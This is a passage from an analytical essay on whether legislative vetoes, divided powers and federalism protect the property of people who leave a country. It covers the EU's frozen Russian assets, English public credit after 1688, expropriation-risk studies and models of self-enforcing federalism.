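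The regulation describes the prohibition as temporary and reversible, with no effect on ownership of the assets. It also bars payment of Russian compensation claims arising from the freeze. Owners therefore face a block on transfers with no required end date.

The Council's right to use Article 122 is disputed. In the regulation, the Council argues that money returned to Russia would help pay for the war and for sabotage inside the EU, and so would damage the European economy. Verfassungsblog's *From Security to Economics* (2025) argues that the freeze is still mainly foreign policy, and that the Council exceeded the powers that the treaties give the EU. The central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the regulation in case T-150/26 (Global Sanctions, *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets*, 2026). Whoever is right, a veto gives an owner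 little security if there is an easy lawful way around it. The governments did not have to repeal the unanimity rule for sanctions, because they found another procedure with the same practical effect, much as the French majority did with Mitterrand.

Spending the assets has proved much harder than holding them. Belgium fought the loan plan in late 2025 because it feared heavy financial consequences and doubted that other countries would share the risk, according to The Brussels Times' *EU: No visible appetite to reopen Russian assets issue* (2026). The member states agreed on a conventional €90 billion loan to Ukraine instead. In August 2026 Sweden, Poland, the Netherlands and Spain asked the Commission to look for new ways to use the assets. Belgium's defence minister, Theo Francken, ruled this out, according to Euractiv's *Belgien lehnt den Einsatz russischer Vermögenswerte für die Ukraine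 entschieden ab*.

Belgium's influence probably comes as much from hosting Euroclear as from having a vote. The Insider's *EU renews work on plan to use frozen €200 billion* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that one option before the Commission in September would have moved the assets to a separate entity. That could have weakened Belgium's hold over them. On 21 October the Belgian prime minister, Bart De Wever, told parliament he was certain that the Commission would not propose a new operation with the assets, though other governments might still try to revive the idea. The Brussels Times' *PM De Wever 'certain' European Commission will not reopen debate* (2026) put the sum at Euroclear at about €185 billion. On 3 December, Kirill Fenin's *Vesti schety* (2026), published in the Russian daily Izvestia, which receives state funding, reported that EU countries were still divided.

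As of late 2026, therefore, the EU has neither returned nor confiscated the reserves. They stay frozen if nobody acts, so governments that want to spend them face the same difficulty as anyone who wants to return them.

### Permission to take and power to take

A country can have many powerful bodies and still have no veto over seizure. This happens when the tax office, the central bank and the security service can each freeze an account without the others' consent. Leavers then have to stay on good terms with all three. In the earlier example, the leavers kept at least 80 when the senate, president and assembly all had to consent. If each could take property separately, the assembly would take 70 and leave them 30, its ideal.

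The economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini analysed this difference in *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997). In their model, politicians can divert public money to themselves, and voters can punish them only by removing them from office. Separating the executive from the legislature helps voters if the two have conflicting interests and must agree on policy. If each can draw on public funds independently, separation can leave voters worse off than they would be under a single ruler.

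A simplified version with made-up numbers shows why. Suppose 100 is available each year and politicians have the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier. A single ruler can take everything once and lose office, or take a smaller amount every year and keep it. Voters have to let the ruler take 10 a year, because that stream is worth 10 / (1 − 0.9) = 100, as much as taking everything once. Now suppose two officials draw on the same fund. Each can take everything except the other's allowance, so voters have to let each take about 9.1 a year, or 18.2 in total. With five officials, the total is almost 36.

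Requiring joint consent removes this race for the money. Persson and his co-authors describe a budget process in which one body proposes the size of the budget and another proposes how to divide it. The second body can keep most of any increase for itself, so the first has little reason to propose a larger budget.

This result is less reassuring for leavers than for voters, because the politicians in the model steal from people who can remove them, and leavers cannot remove anyone. The restraint also depends on the two bodies staying in conflict over the proceeds, and it disappears if they can agree on a split in advance. Tsebelis leaves most such bargains out of his theory, because players who can trade favours across issues might accept almost any outcome.

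### The cost of too many vetoes

The best-known case of excessive veto power is the Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth. Under the liberum veto, any deputy in its parliament, the Sejm, could end a session and void everything it had passed. Władysław Siciński was the first to break up a session this way, in 1652, when he refused to let the Sejm extend its sitting. The veto then became common, and magnates and foreign courts sometimes paid deputies to use it. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, which ended in 1763, only one Sejm passed any laws.

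Poland's liberum veto made it very hard for the king to tax the nobles or take their land, but it also made it hard to pay for an army that could match those of the country's neighbours. Russia, Prussia and Austria divided Poland in three partitions between 1772 and 1795. Reformers abolished the veto in the constitution of May 1791, after the first partition and too late to prevent the others. The veto was not the only cause of the partitions, since the neighbours had their own ambitions and sometimes intervened to stop reform. The veto had protected nobles from dispossession by a Polish majority, but it did not bind the foreign rulers who took over.

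Each additional veto over spending makes it less likely that the dominant power will send police or pay for courts to protect people who leave. The European single market shows how much vetoes can hold up government action. According to Tsebelis, European governments had for years decided by unanimity by custom. After the Single European Act introduced qualified majority voting in practice in 1987, they passed hundreds of new laws and completed the single market within five years.

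Tsebelis also expects deadlock to give judges and officials more freedom, because legislators who cannot agree cannot pass a law to overrule them. His example is the US Supreme Court, which ended school segregation while Congress was unlikely to act. An independent judge might protect leavers, but they might do badly under an independent official who dislikes them. In presidential systems, he thinks a government that cannot respond to a crisis may give way to a military regime, and if that happened, leavers would lose every veto at once.

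A constitution could reduce these drawbacks by requiring many consents to take property and few to defend or release it. The veto players would have to decide which kind of measure they were considering, and this would be difficult. A levy on absent owners, for example, might pay for the police who guard their houses, or it might be a confiscation presented as a tax.

### When the executive ignores the law

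Veto-player theory concerns changes in the law, but a ruler with soldiers may seize property without changing the law first. Tsebelis quotes the Roman historian Livy on the tribunes, who represented the common people and could block public business. Livy complained that the veto gave them only a means of protest while their opponents held executive power.

Assadi uses the treatment of the Cherokees as evidence that broken promises are costly. It also shows that a legal veto may achieve little. In *Worcester v. Georgia* (1832), the US Supreme Court held that Georgia's laws had no force on Cherokee land. Georgia disregarded the ruling, President Andrew Jackson did not enforce it, and federal troops expelled most of the remaining Cherokees in 1838.

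A veto can still make seizure harder if it changes how other people behave. When a senate publicly refuses a confiscation bill, officials and residents all learn at the same moment that any seizure would be illegal. Hadfield and Weingast consider this kind of shared signal necessary for collective punishment. The senate's refusal may also make the administrators in Dragu and Polborn's model more willing to refuse to carry out a seizure.

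In the earlier example, honouring the promise was worth 50 to the dominant power, and seizure was worth 100. Suppose that officials refuse an illegal order with probability *q*, and that the leavers stop trading with the power after any attempt, whether or not it succeeds. An attempt is then worth 100(1 − *q*) on average, so the power is better off keeping its word only if the chance of refusal is more than half. If the leavers went on trading after a failed attempt, even a 90 percent chance of refusal would not deter the power, because it would lose nothing by trying.

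## Have vetoes reduced seizure in practice?

The best-known evidence that vetoes protect property comes from England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688, when the Crown could no longer change the terms of its debts without Parliament's consent. In *Constitutions and Commitment*, North and Weingast (1989) looked at how lenders responded. Lenders who expect the Crown to default will charge more interest or refuse to lend, so the amount it borrows and the interest rate it pays give a rough measure of how far people believe its promises.

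### Lending to the English Crown

Before 1688, lenders had good reason to distrust the Crown. In 1617 James I borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10 percent. When the year ended he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8 percent in 1624 and repaid nothing until 1628. It obtained this forced loan by threats because it could not borrow on terms it was willing to pay. Charles II could borrow more freely, but in 1672 he stopped payment on more than £1 million of debt.

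After the Glorious Revolution, the king could no longer make law by royal prerogative or dismiss judges who ruled against him, and a Parliament of wealthy people could block changes to the terms of his loans. North and Weingast argue that this arrangement was self-enforcing because Parliament had removed one king and could remove another. Parliament also gave William III enough tax revenue to fight a major war against France, so he had less reason to rob his creditors.

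Divided control of spending made it harder for Parliament to seize property itself. Only the Crown could propose spending and only Parliament could fund it, so neither could hand out favours alone. Independent courts also limited what both could do. North and Weingast add that the royal administration that had once enforced such seizures had been gone since 1641, and that many interests would have opposed building a new one.

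Government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697 and £54 million in 1720. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14 percent in 1693 to between 6 and 8 percent at the end of the decade, and to 3 percent in the 1730s. A borrower who suddenly needs much more money would normally pay a higher rate. North and Weingast conclude that lenders had come to see the government as a much less risky borrower.

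### Who held the vetoes

Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, agrees that vetoes make promises more credible on average, but argues that they are neither necessary nor sufficient for credibility. Interest rates on English government debt took more than thirty years to fall to the level the Estates of Holland paid, and they rose again during that time. The constitution had not changed when they rose, so something else must explain the increase.

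Most members of both houses of Parliament owned land, and a landowner could gain from default because the government would then need less land tax to service its debts. If landowners hold every veto, a second or third veto gives lenders no more protection than the first, an example of what Tsebelis calls absorption. Stasavage concludes that a veto protects lenders only if its holder wants the government to pay them.

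In England, financiers held only about 10 to 15 percent of the seats in the House of Commons, but they belonged to the Whig party, whose landowning members agreed with them about religion, the royal succession and war with France. In return for support on those issues, the landowners voted to repay the government's debt, and even to raise the tax on their own land. Whig leaders enforced the bargain by influencing the choice of candidates and punishing members who voted against the party. The Tories disliked both the debt and the land tax.

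Stasavage compares party control with the government's credit:

| Years | Who was in control | The government's credit |
|---|---|---|
| 1701–1708 | Divided; the Whigs held the House of Lords | Fairly low interest rates |
| 1708–1710 | Whigs | Low rates |
| 1710–1714 | Tories | Higher rates; a forced exchange of navy debts for shares in the new South Sea Company |
| From 1715 | Whigs | Much lower rates, helped by peace |

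Shares in the Bank of England, which managed much of the government's debt, fell by 20 percent between July 1710, when the queen appointed Tory ministers, and early November, a month after the Tories won the Commons. England had been at war since 1702, so the war alone does not explain the timing. Stasavage also ran a regression on government loans between 1690 and 1730, allowing for the amount borrowed, inflation and a general fall in the return on capital. He estimated that interest rates were about two percentage points lower under full Whig control than under full Tory control, though the figure is approximate because he had few loans to study. One sentence in his manuscript swaps the parties, but the regression and the rest of the argument support this reading.

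The fall in the Bank's shares is hard to reconcile with one part of his account. He argues that before 1708 the House of Lords was enough to protect lenders, because the Whigs there could block any change to the Bank's charter and the Bank could withhold money from a government that defaulted. In the autumn of 1710 the Whigs still controlled the Lords, but the shares fell anyway. Investors may have guessed that this veto would not last, and in 1712 the Whigs did lose their majority when Queen Anne created twelve Tory peers.

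In France, by comparison, an assembly might have made things worse. After Louis XIV died, the duc de Saint-Simon proposed calling the Estates General, a national assembly that had not met since 1614. He thought it would be useful because it would default. Most of the deputies would come from the provinces and most of the king's creditors were Paris financiers, so he expected the deputies to choose bankruptcy over new taxes and spare the Regent the blame. The Regent defaulted without calling the Estates. Nobody can know how they would have voted, but Saint-Simon's forecast suggests that an assembly that does not represent people who leave may let a ruler avoid blame for a seizure he would have hesitated to order himself.

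### A king on a short allowance

The political scientist Gary Cox thinks that North and Weingast mistook a symptom for the underlying problem. In *War, Moral Hazard, and Ministerial Responsibility* (2011), he identifies that problem as moral hazard, the tendency to act recklessly when others will bear the consequences. The remedy was to hold the king's advisers responsible for what the Crown did. *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?* (2012) explains how Parliament gained the means to do this.

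It began by granting taxes for short periods. James II had received most of his revenue for life, but William III got the customs duties for six months, then another six months, then one year, four years and five. Cox measures Parliament's hold over a king as

T(1 + r)⁻ⁿ / (P + T),

where T is the yearly revenue that Parliament can end in n years, P is the king's permanent revenue and r is the rate at which he discounts the future. William and Mary had about £2.9 million a year, of which some £0.7 million was permanent. If Parliament could end the rest in one year and r is 10 percent, the result is 69 percent. For James II it was 7 percent.

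Parliament also gained a veto over new borrowing, so a king could not make up for a small allowance by borrowing from bankers. Parliament authorised loans worth about 5 percent of Crown income a year under James II and 46 percent in 1699–1700, when England was at peace. Long-term funded debt, which had not existed before 1693, reached £29.6 million in 1715.

Cox doubts that anyone could have a veto over default. If the taxes set aside for a loan bring in too little, the government needs a new law to pay the lender, and either the Crown or Parliament can cause a partial default by refusing to pass it. Here again, vetoes protect whatever happens when nobody acts, which in this case is partial default. Someone who leaves with a government pension is in the same position as the lender whenever payment depends on new money.

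Cox is less troubled by the slow fall in interest rates than North and Weingast's other critics are. A high rate makes default more tempting, so cautious lenders respond to an unreliable king mainly by lending him less. On this view, the sudden appearance of long-term debt matters more than the interest rate on it. Cox's figures for 1699–1700 also make it hard to attribute the whole change to the war.

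The last piece was ministerial responsibility, which meant that the king had to act on the advice of ministers, and Parliament could force out a minister whose advice it disliked by threatening to withhold money. Forcing out a minister was much less dangerous than overthrowing the king or leaving an army unpaid in the field, so the threat was easier to believe. Ministerial responsibility could also help people who leave, since a minister who stopped their savings at the border could lose his job. But Parliament would have to care enough to remove him, and its threat worked because the king needed its money again every year.

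### Insurers' ratings of political risk

Foreign firms can buy insurance against expropriation and against transfer risk, the risk that a government will stop them from converting their money and taking it out of the country. Insurers therefore rate countries for both risks, and political scientists have compared these ratings with the number and strength of vetoes in each country.

Jensen's *Measuring Risk* uses ratings from 1 (safest) to 7 by ONDD, the Belgian export credit agency. These are risk categories, not prices that firms paid, although the paper calls them insurance premiums. The paper measures vetoes with an index by Witold Henisz, which rises with the number of institutions that can block a policy change and accounts for whether the same party controls several of them.

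Countries with stronger vetoes tended to have lower expropriation and transfer risk. Jensen estimated that moving a country from the average level of constraint to the highest would raise its chance of the safest expropriation rating by 18 percentage points. The same change would lower its chance of a transfer risk rating of 5 or 6 by about 18 points. Jensen calls the effects marginal in the abstract but writes in the conclusion that constraints "greatly reduce transfer risk". An effect of this size seems to fall between those two descriptions.

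Democracy was associated with a lower risk of expropriation but made no detectable difference to transfer risk. Jensen's explanation is that voters normally punish a leader who frightens off investors, but most transfer restrictions come during financial crises, when the leader's reputation has already suffered and breaking one more promise does little further harm. This matters to emigrants because many people leave during a crisis.

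Vetoes may also restrain some dictators. *Covert Confiscation* (Esberg and Perlman, 2021) reports that Wilson and Wright (2015) found that legislatures can reduce expropriation in autocracies, depending on whether the regime is personalist, meaning that one leader holds more power than the party or army. That fits Stasavage's argument, because legislators who owe their seats to the ruler have little reason to refuse him.

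Graham, Johnston and Kingsley (2015) reexamined the Belgian ratings over a longer period in *Even Constrained Governments Steal*, a working paper from the Blavatnik School of Government at Oxford. They reached a different conclusion about transfers.

| | Jensen | Graham and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 128 for expropriation, 82 for transfers | Up to 139, all developing |
| Period | One set of ratings | From 2002 for expropriation, from 1994 for transfers |
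| Main comparison | Between countries | Within each country over time |
| More vetoes and expropriation risk | Lower | Lower, by 0.6 of a standard deviation |
| More vetoes and transfer risk | Lower | No detectable change |

The working paper describes the 0.6 as the effect of a one-standard-deviation increase in constraints. But Henisz's index runs from 0 to 1, so unless the researchers rescaled it, 0.6 is the effect of moving from no constraint to the maximum. In that case, a realistic reform would have a much smaller effect.

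The two studies may disagree because countries with many vetoes differ from others in lasting ways, such as having sounder banks or fewer past crises. Jensen's estimate for vetoes could include the effect of those differences, while following each country over time removes it. But constitutions change slowly, so there are few changes within countries to study. The working paper's estimate for transfers is close to zero but also imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from a fall of about a quarter of a standard deviation to a rise of about a third.

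Graham and colleagues found that vetoes restrain governments from expropriating property more than from blocking transfers. This finding is therefore better supported than the claim that vetoes have no effect on transfers, but the difference between the two effects is only just statistically significant. Both studies also depend on one insurer's ratings, which reflect its analysts' opinions. If those analysts find parliaments reassuring, some of the link between vetoes and safety may exist only in the ratings.

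### Why blocked transfers matter most to leavers

A ban on taking money abroad may be no more than a nuisance to owners who stay, since they can usually spend it at home, but it can make an emigrant's life savings useless.

Such restrictions are common. According to Graham and colleagues, the Overseas Private Investment Corporation, then the US government's investment insurer, attributed 60 percent of its claims between 1966 and 2009 to transfer problems and 23 percent to expropriation. But expropriation does more damage each time. Jensen reports that it accounted for 84 percent of the money the insurer paid out between 1991 and 2004.

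Argentina used both methods within a year. In April 2012 its government took 51 percent of the oil company YPF from the Spanish firm Repsol, a stake worth about $10.5 billion. It had also restricted the exchange of pesos for dollars, and Graham and colleagues estimate that by January 2013 the government was gaining about $225 million a day from people who had to buy pesos at the official rate. At that pace, the currency rules would have brought in more in 47 trading days than the YPF seizure did.

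People trying to exchange pesos for dollars had the opposite problem. The official rate was 4.95 pesos to the dollar and the black-market rate was 7.4. An emigrant with 740,000 pesos therefore had about $149,000 at the official rate, but could get only $100,000 on the black market.

The seizure of YPF made headlines worldwide, while currency rules are technical and governments usually call them temporary. One investor told Graham and colleagues that "it happens in banks, under the table on dark Saturday nights". Residents may even gain from these rules, because money that cannot leave has to be spent or invested at home. Many governments also regard limits on transfers as normal economic policy, so nobody can be sure that a given limit breaks a promise.

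In Graham and colleagues' model, the expected political cost of a taking is ρ × c, where ρ is the chance that veto players notice it and hold the government to account, and c is what the government loses if they do. Strong vetoes can change how a government takes property without stopping it, as in this example with invented figures:

| | Gain | Expected cost with weak vetoes | Expected cost with strong vetoes |
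|---|---|---|---|
| Seize the assets | 100 | 0.5 × 80 = 40 | 0.9 × 100 = 90 |
| Block transfers | 40 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | 0.3 × 50 = 15 |

With weak vetoes, the government's net gain is 60 from seizing property and only 30 from blocking transfers, so it seizes. With strong vetoes, its net gain is 10 from seizure and 25 from blocking transfers, so it blocks them. The leavers still lose, but less than before. To deter both, the vetoes would also have to raise the expected penalty for blocking transfers to at least 40. Raising the chance of being called to account from 0.3 to 0.8 would be enough, even with no harsher penalty.

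A clear public rule is one way to raise that chance. Graham and colleagues expect vetoes to become more effective against transfer restrictions if governments ever agree that investors have a right to take their money home. A legal deadline for transfers could do the same for leavers. Taking the decision away from officials would help even more. In *Marketing Sovereign Promises*, Cox's system for making official promises believable includes removing the legal discretion of both policymakers and administrators over whether to keep them. For leavers, that would mean banks had to send their money on request, without a permit.

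### Taking property without a vote

Governments can also take the property itself without asking a legislature. Esberg and Perlman studied 628 expropriations of foreign investments in 89 developing countries between 1960 and 2006. About 55 percent of those they could classify were overt, meaning the state took the property by an open legal act such as nationalisation. They call the rest covert and divide them into three kinds.

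In a forced sale, the owner sells to the state at a low price under threat. In 2008, Bolivia's energy minister told reporters that the state's takeover of four energy companies was not a forced sale, since the companies had sent letters accepting the nationalisation decree. In a coerced renegotiation, the owner keeps the business but accepts worse terms. Jamaica raised its levies on foreign-owned bauxite mines by 470 percent in 1974, while its prime minister said he was open to discussion.

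The remaining kind, intervention, happens outside the law. In 2003, 25 policemen took over the offices of an American-owned telephone company in Côte d'Ivoire. The government said it deplored the incident and had never expropriated a foreign company. A legislature has nothing to veto in such a case, and the ruler can deny having given an order.

Even when a covert taking comes before the legislature, legislators may see only an agreement the owner has already signed. They may also be more willing to approve it than an open seizure. In 2012 Kyrgyzstan's parliament blocked an attempt to nationalise a gold mine belonging to the Canadian company Centerra, but let a commission work on a revised contract that favoured the government.

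Esberg and Perlman measured legislative constraint with an index from 0 to 1, based on how well the legislature and other state bodies can question and investigate the executive. Among governments that did expropriate, moving from the lower to the upper quartile of this index reduced the likelihood of using an overt method by 24.3 percent. Across 3,826 country-years, including those with no expropriation, full legislative constraint was associated with 0.126 fewer overt takings a year than no constraint, or about one fewer every eight years. The reduction in covert takings was 0.025 a year, or one every forty years, which is too small to distinguish from no effect.

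These results probably make vetoes look more effective than they are, because researchers are more likely to miss a coerced contract than a nationalisation. If strongly constrained governments are also the best at hiding their takings, more of those takings will go unrecorded. The study covers only deliberate transfers of ownership or value from foreign investors, so it leaves out most harm from regulation and all losses from inflation.

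Revolutionary France shows how large such losses can be. Stasavage recounts that the new National Assembly voted in 1789 to honour all the old monarchy's debts. The assembly and its successors then printed so much money that by August 1794 prices in Paris were rising by 60 percent a month. Creditors kept their legal claims, but these were soon worth very little.

### Owners with nothing more to lend

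All these studies concern lenders or foreign firms, which can threaten to withhold future money, whereas most people who leave cannot. A king who cheated the Bank of England would have found it hard to borrow again. In Jensen's account, voters punish a leader who expropriates because foreign investors may stay away until the leader has gone. Esberg and Perlman expect legislators to object when a seizure threatens investments that they or their supporters hold.

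Lenders lose this protection when a ruler can replace them. England's Jews had been a useful source of money for Edward I, but North and Weingast note that he confiscated their wealth in the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating on a larger scale. He expelled the Jews in 1290.

The estimates for foreign firms are therefore likely to be too optimistic for people who leave, though there are exceptions. Many legislators have relatives abroad, and where the diaspora is large and popular, they might defend an emigrant's savings more readily than an oil company's wells. They might still favor the oil company if the country regards emigrants as traitors.

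The tendency to choose quieter methods probably carries over better from foreign firms to emigrants. It depends on how visible a taking is and whom it hurts at home, and emigrants are usually less visible than a large company. A foreign firm has lawyers and often an embassy to publicise its complaint, while an emigrant whose bank keeps asking for another document may never learn that thousands of others have received the same letter.

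Stasavage's condition also applies to leavers. The English financiers did not need a majority, because landowners in their party protected them in return for votes on other matters. Leavers usually have no votes to offer, but relatives, banks that hold emigrants' deposits and minorities who may want to leave later could bargain on their behalf. These allies would need a party that can get its members to vote together, and they would have to keep the bargain worthwhile after every election.

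Emigrants who still send money home more closely resemble the lenders in these studies. If a million emigrants support their families through the banking system, a government that freezes their accounts may lose the next month's remittances, and their families will complain. A community that cuts all its ties has to rely on veto players with other reasons to protect it.

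## Does dividing power among territories protect people who leave?

A local government that competes with its neighbours for taxpayers has a reason to treat people well even if no official cares about them. In a country with a single government, a shopkeeper who fears confiscation can only put up with it or emigrate. A federation divides authority between a central government and territories such as provinces, so the shopkeeper can also move to the next province and pay taxes there. Weingast argues that the threat of people leaving restrains governments if the federation meets the five conditions of market-preserving federalism.

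### The five conditions

Weingast (2007), in *Second Generation Fiscal Federalism*, uses these conditions to explain why some federations grow rich while others stay poor.

| Condition | What it requires | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchy | Several levels of government, each with a defined scope | There is no federation |
| Local autonomy | Provinces regulate their own economies and provide most local services | Provinces can't offer anything different, so people gain little by moving |
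| Common market | The centre keeps goods, labour and capital free to cross provincial borders | Each province can exploit people who are unable to go elsewhere |
| Hard budget constraints | Every government bears the cost of its own overspending | Provinces can drive taxpayers away and live on bailouts |
| Institutionalised authority | The centre can't change the division of powers alone | The centre can threaten any province that resists it |

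Many federations fall short. Carlos Salinas, president of Mexico from 1988 to 1994, removed more than half of the state governors, so a governor who quarrelled with him risked losing office. In Argentina in the 1980s and Brazil in the 1990s, state governments spent without limit until the federal government had to bail them out, and hyperinflation followed.

Competition can deter a seizure. Suppose a province has twenty firms, each with assets of 100, and each pays 5 a year in tax. At the discount factor of 0.9 used earlier, one firm's future taxes are worth 50 to the province. If the province seizes a firm's assets, it gains 100 but loses that firm's future taxes, for a net gain of 50. If one other firm moves away in alarm, the province breaks even, and if two move, it ends up 50 worse off than if it had seized nothing.

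The restraint is much weaker if the province keeps little of the tax it collects. Suppose it has to pass on nine-tenths of its taxes but can keep everything it seizes. Each firm is then worth only 5 to it, and it would profit from seizing one unless all nineteen others left. Weingast describes an extreme case in which the centre pools all revenue and shares it equally among *n* provinces. A province then gets back only 1/*n* of each extra unit of tax it raises. In Argentina, with 23 provinces, that would be about four centavos in the peso.

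The share of additional revenue that subnational governments actually keep differs widely. According to the estimates Weingast collects, Russian cities kept about 10 percent of each additional unit of revenue and Mexican states kept 23 percent in 1995. Chinese provinces kept 89 percent between 1981 and 1992.

Competition restrains only the provinces, because there are many of them and only one centre. Protection from robbery by the centre depends mainly on the fifth condition, and Weingast admits that scholars know too little about what makes it hold. Many of them point to political parties. If national leaders control the parties, they can make local leaders accept a loss of power, as happened in Mexico. If neither national nor local leaders dominate, both will guard their own powers, as in Weingast's example of the United States.

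Weingast also points out that for three centuries the richest country in the world has almost always been a federation. He lists the Dutch Republic, England and the United States. England fits only loosely, since its one Parliament could overrule any local authority, and Weingast calls it federal in practice though not in law. The list is too short to separate the effect of federalism from that of trade, empire or luck.

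### Moving to another province and leaving the federation

The threat to move protects people best before they carry it out. Once a firm has left, the province has lost that firm's taxes whether or not it seizes the warehouse left behind. In the example, the province now gains the full 100 from the seizure and ends up worse off only if at least three other firms leave. Other firms may well stay if they believe the province robs only those who have already gone.

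People who move within the federation still have some protection. The centre has to police the common market, and their new province wants them to bring their savings because it now collects their taxes. The old province may also have a reason to respect their land. Weingast notes that a city that relies on property taxes wants high land prices. Buyers will pay less for a house if they think the city may rob its owners, so the city benefits from letting departing families sell at a fair price. The buyer then becomes a resident whose taxes the city wants to keep.

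Much of this protection ends at the federation's border. The common market does not extend to emigrants. The centre usually controls the currency and the rules on sending money abroad, without competition from other governments inside the country. The centre and the province may also both tax the same abandoned property, like the officials in an earlier example who could each draw on one fund.

A region that becomes independent also has no internal check on its government comparable to those in a federation, as Weingast, Qian and Montinola observe in *Federalism, Chinese Style*, a 1994 working paper. Its leaders can put up trade barriers and stop people from moving. Secession may therefore protect residents' property from the old central government but expose it to their new one.

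Provinces will still compete for outsiders who have new money to invest. In 1979 China set up four special economic zones. Three were in the part of Guangdong province near Hong Kong, and the fourth was in Fujian, across the strait from Taiwan. Many people in Hong Kong and Taiwan had family ties to these provinces. Foreign investment in China rose from $4.5 billion in 1985 to $19.2 billion in 1992, and the share administered by provinces rather than central ministries rose from 35 to 68 percent. Emigrants who wanted to build a factory could expect a welcome under this arrangement, but it did much less for those who only wanted to recover a house.

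### Two dilemmas and a threat to stop paying

A federation can fail because its centre becomes strong enough to overpower the provinces, or because each province leaves the common work to the others. In *Self-Enforcing Federalism*, de Figueiredo and Weingast (1997) call these the two fundamental dilemmas of federalism and point out that solving one makes the other worse. A centre with enough money and soldiers to discipline a province that won't pay can also rob one that does. Provinces therefore face the same strong-state dilemma as property owners.

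Their model starts without a centre. Each of *n* states either contributes 1 to a common purpose, such as defence, or contributes nothing. The states share the benefits equally, and each unit contributed produces benefits worth θ in total. If any state fails to pay, all the others stop paying for good. This threat can keep everyone paying only in a group no larger than

n* = θ(1 − d) / (1 − dθ),

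where *d* is the discount factor and *dθ* is less than 1. With *d* at 0.9 and θ at 1.1, eleven states can manage without a centre and twelve can't. If θ falls to 1.05, even two states will fail. When *dθ* is 1 or more, the formula no longer applies, and a group of any size can cooperate.

A centre can help by fining states that don't pay. If it catches one offender in four, the fine has to be at least four times the contribution. But the centre then holds everyone's money. Suppose it returns a share *x* of each contribution as public goods and keeps the rest, and that all the states leave if it ever keeps everything. The centre will return at most a share *d*, because above that it would gain more by taking the whole sum once and losing the federation. The states will accept no less than 1/θ, because below that they get back less than they pay in.

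With *d* at 0.9 and θ at 1.5, the centre can keep anything between 10 and 33 percent, and the model does not predict where in this range it will settle. A constitution can help the states agree on a limit. If they agree beforehand to leave as soon as the centre keeps more than 10 percent, it can keep only 10. Game theorists call such a plan a trigger strategy, because a defined act sets off the punishment. The states use another trigger strategy against unjust fines, in which they all stop contributing if the centre fines a state that nobody has caught cheating. This is the same kind of coordinated resistance as in Weingast's game of a sovereign and two groups.

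These threats work less well when a state that secedes has to pay an exit cost *c* to the centre. The highest share the centre will return falls to 1 − (1 − d)(1 + dc), and the lowest share the states will accept falls to (1 − c(1 − d))/θ. With the same figures as before and an exit cost of 2, the limits are as follows.

| Case | Highest share the centre will return | Lowest share the states will accept |
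|---|---|---|
| Leaving is free | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Leaving costs a state 2, which the centre receives | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Leaving costs a state 2, but the centre gains nothing | 0.90 | 0.53 |

A state that gets back a share of 0.53 receives benefits worth only 0.8 for every unit it contributes. It would have been better off never joining, but it stays because leaving would make it even worse off. De Figueiredo and Weingast also find that the centre gives least to the states that would find it hardest to leave. If the centre designs the federation, it makes leaving as damaging as it can while keeping the states willing to take part.

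This gives the centre a reason to seize property that people leave behind, which imposes an exit cost on them. The centre gains more than the property itself, because the seizure shows everyone who remains what they could lose by leaving. In the example, the minimum the centre must keep from each state rises from 0.10 to 0.28 a year. With ten states, that is an extra 1.8 a year, with a present value of 18. A centre worried about further departures could therefore profit from seizing property that is worth very little.

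The other states could make the seizure of a former member's property one of their triggers, and any state that might want to leave one day would have a reason to agree. But the former member can't help enforce the agreement, because it no longer makes payments it could withhold. Another possible remedy, shown in the last row of the table, is for the centre to gain nothing when a state leaves, for instance because the property is out of its reach or a war would end in stalemate. The exit cost then gives the centre no reason to break its word, though the centre can still exploit the states' reluctance to leave.

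De Figueiredo and Weingast illustrate both dilemmas with the early United States. Under the Articles of Confederation, Congress asked the states for money to pay for defence, and many refused. A single state could block a federal tax, as Rhode Island did in 1782 and New York in 1786. The Constitution gave the new government power to tax, but it also set clearer limits on what that government could do, so that states could tell when it overstepped.

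In the nullification crisis of 1828–1833, South Carolina claimed the right to set aside federal laws and to leave the Union. De Figueiredo and Weingast argue that such a right would have let states leave without penalty and broken up the federation. President Andrew Jackson defeated the claim, but his party also accepted that the federal government should have almost no role in regulating the economy, which kept the government from interfering with slavery. This limit was self-enforcing for a generation because the party that honoured it kept winning elections. The "property" it protected included millions of enslaved people, who could not leave their owners and had no state government to represent them.

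De Figueiredo's (2005) version, published under the same title, keeps the central requirement that both the centre and the states must have incentives to meet their obligations. *Constructing Self-Enforcing Federalism in the Early United States and Modern Russia* applies the approach to a centre that has become too strong. As the centre becomes able to take more from its regions, they lose their reason to take part. But if leaving would be even worse for them, the federation may last while the centre keeps taking from them.

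### China's provinces and the centre

China is a hard test of the theory because its courts were not independent and could not protect property from the central government. Its economy still grew by about nine percent a year in the fifteen years before 1994. Weingast, Qian and Montinola attribute much of this growth to political decentralisation that protected the market reforms.

Starting in 1980, each province signed a contract with the central government on how to divide the province's tax revenue. Of 35 provinces and cities, 19 could keep everything they collected beyond a set amount, and another ten shared their revenue up to a limit and kept everything above it. Local officials therefore gained when local business grew.

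Township and village governments, which also owned many firms, faced especially hard budget constraints because they could not print money or put up trade barriers. In 1989 about three million of their enterprises went bankrupt or were taken over by competitors, while the state rescued almost all of its own loss-making firms.

Two neighbouring prefectures show how competition can change policy. When Guangdong freed its prices in 1980, goods began to flow from Binzhou, in Hunan, across the border to Shaoguan, in Guangdong. Binzhou's officials set up tax offices along the border to stop this. Years later, they saw that Shaoguan had become much richer. In 1988 the central government let Binzhou adopt some of the same reforms. Binzhou then removed the border offices and collected far more tax from the new trade than the offices had ever brought in.

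Jiangxi province did the opposite. In 1985 its farmers were selling pigs to richer neighbouring provinces, and the price of pork in Jiangxi's cities was rising. The province imposed a levy, in effect an exit tax, on every pig that left, and called it a "hog development fund". Counties and even townships opened their own collection offices to get some of the money, and pig production fell dramatically. Jiangxi could impose the levy because China had no effective common market, which Weingast and his colleagues list among the system's main weaknesses.

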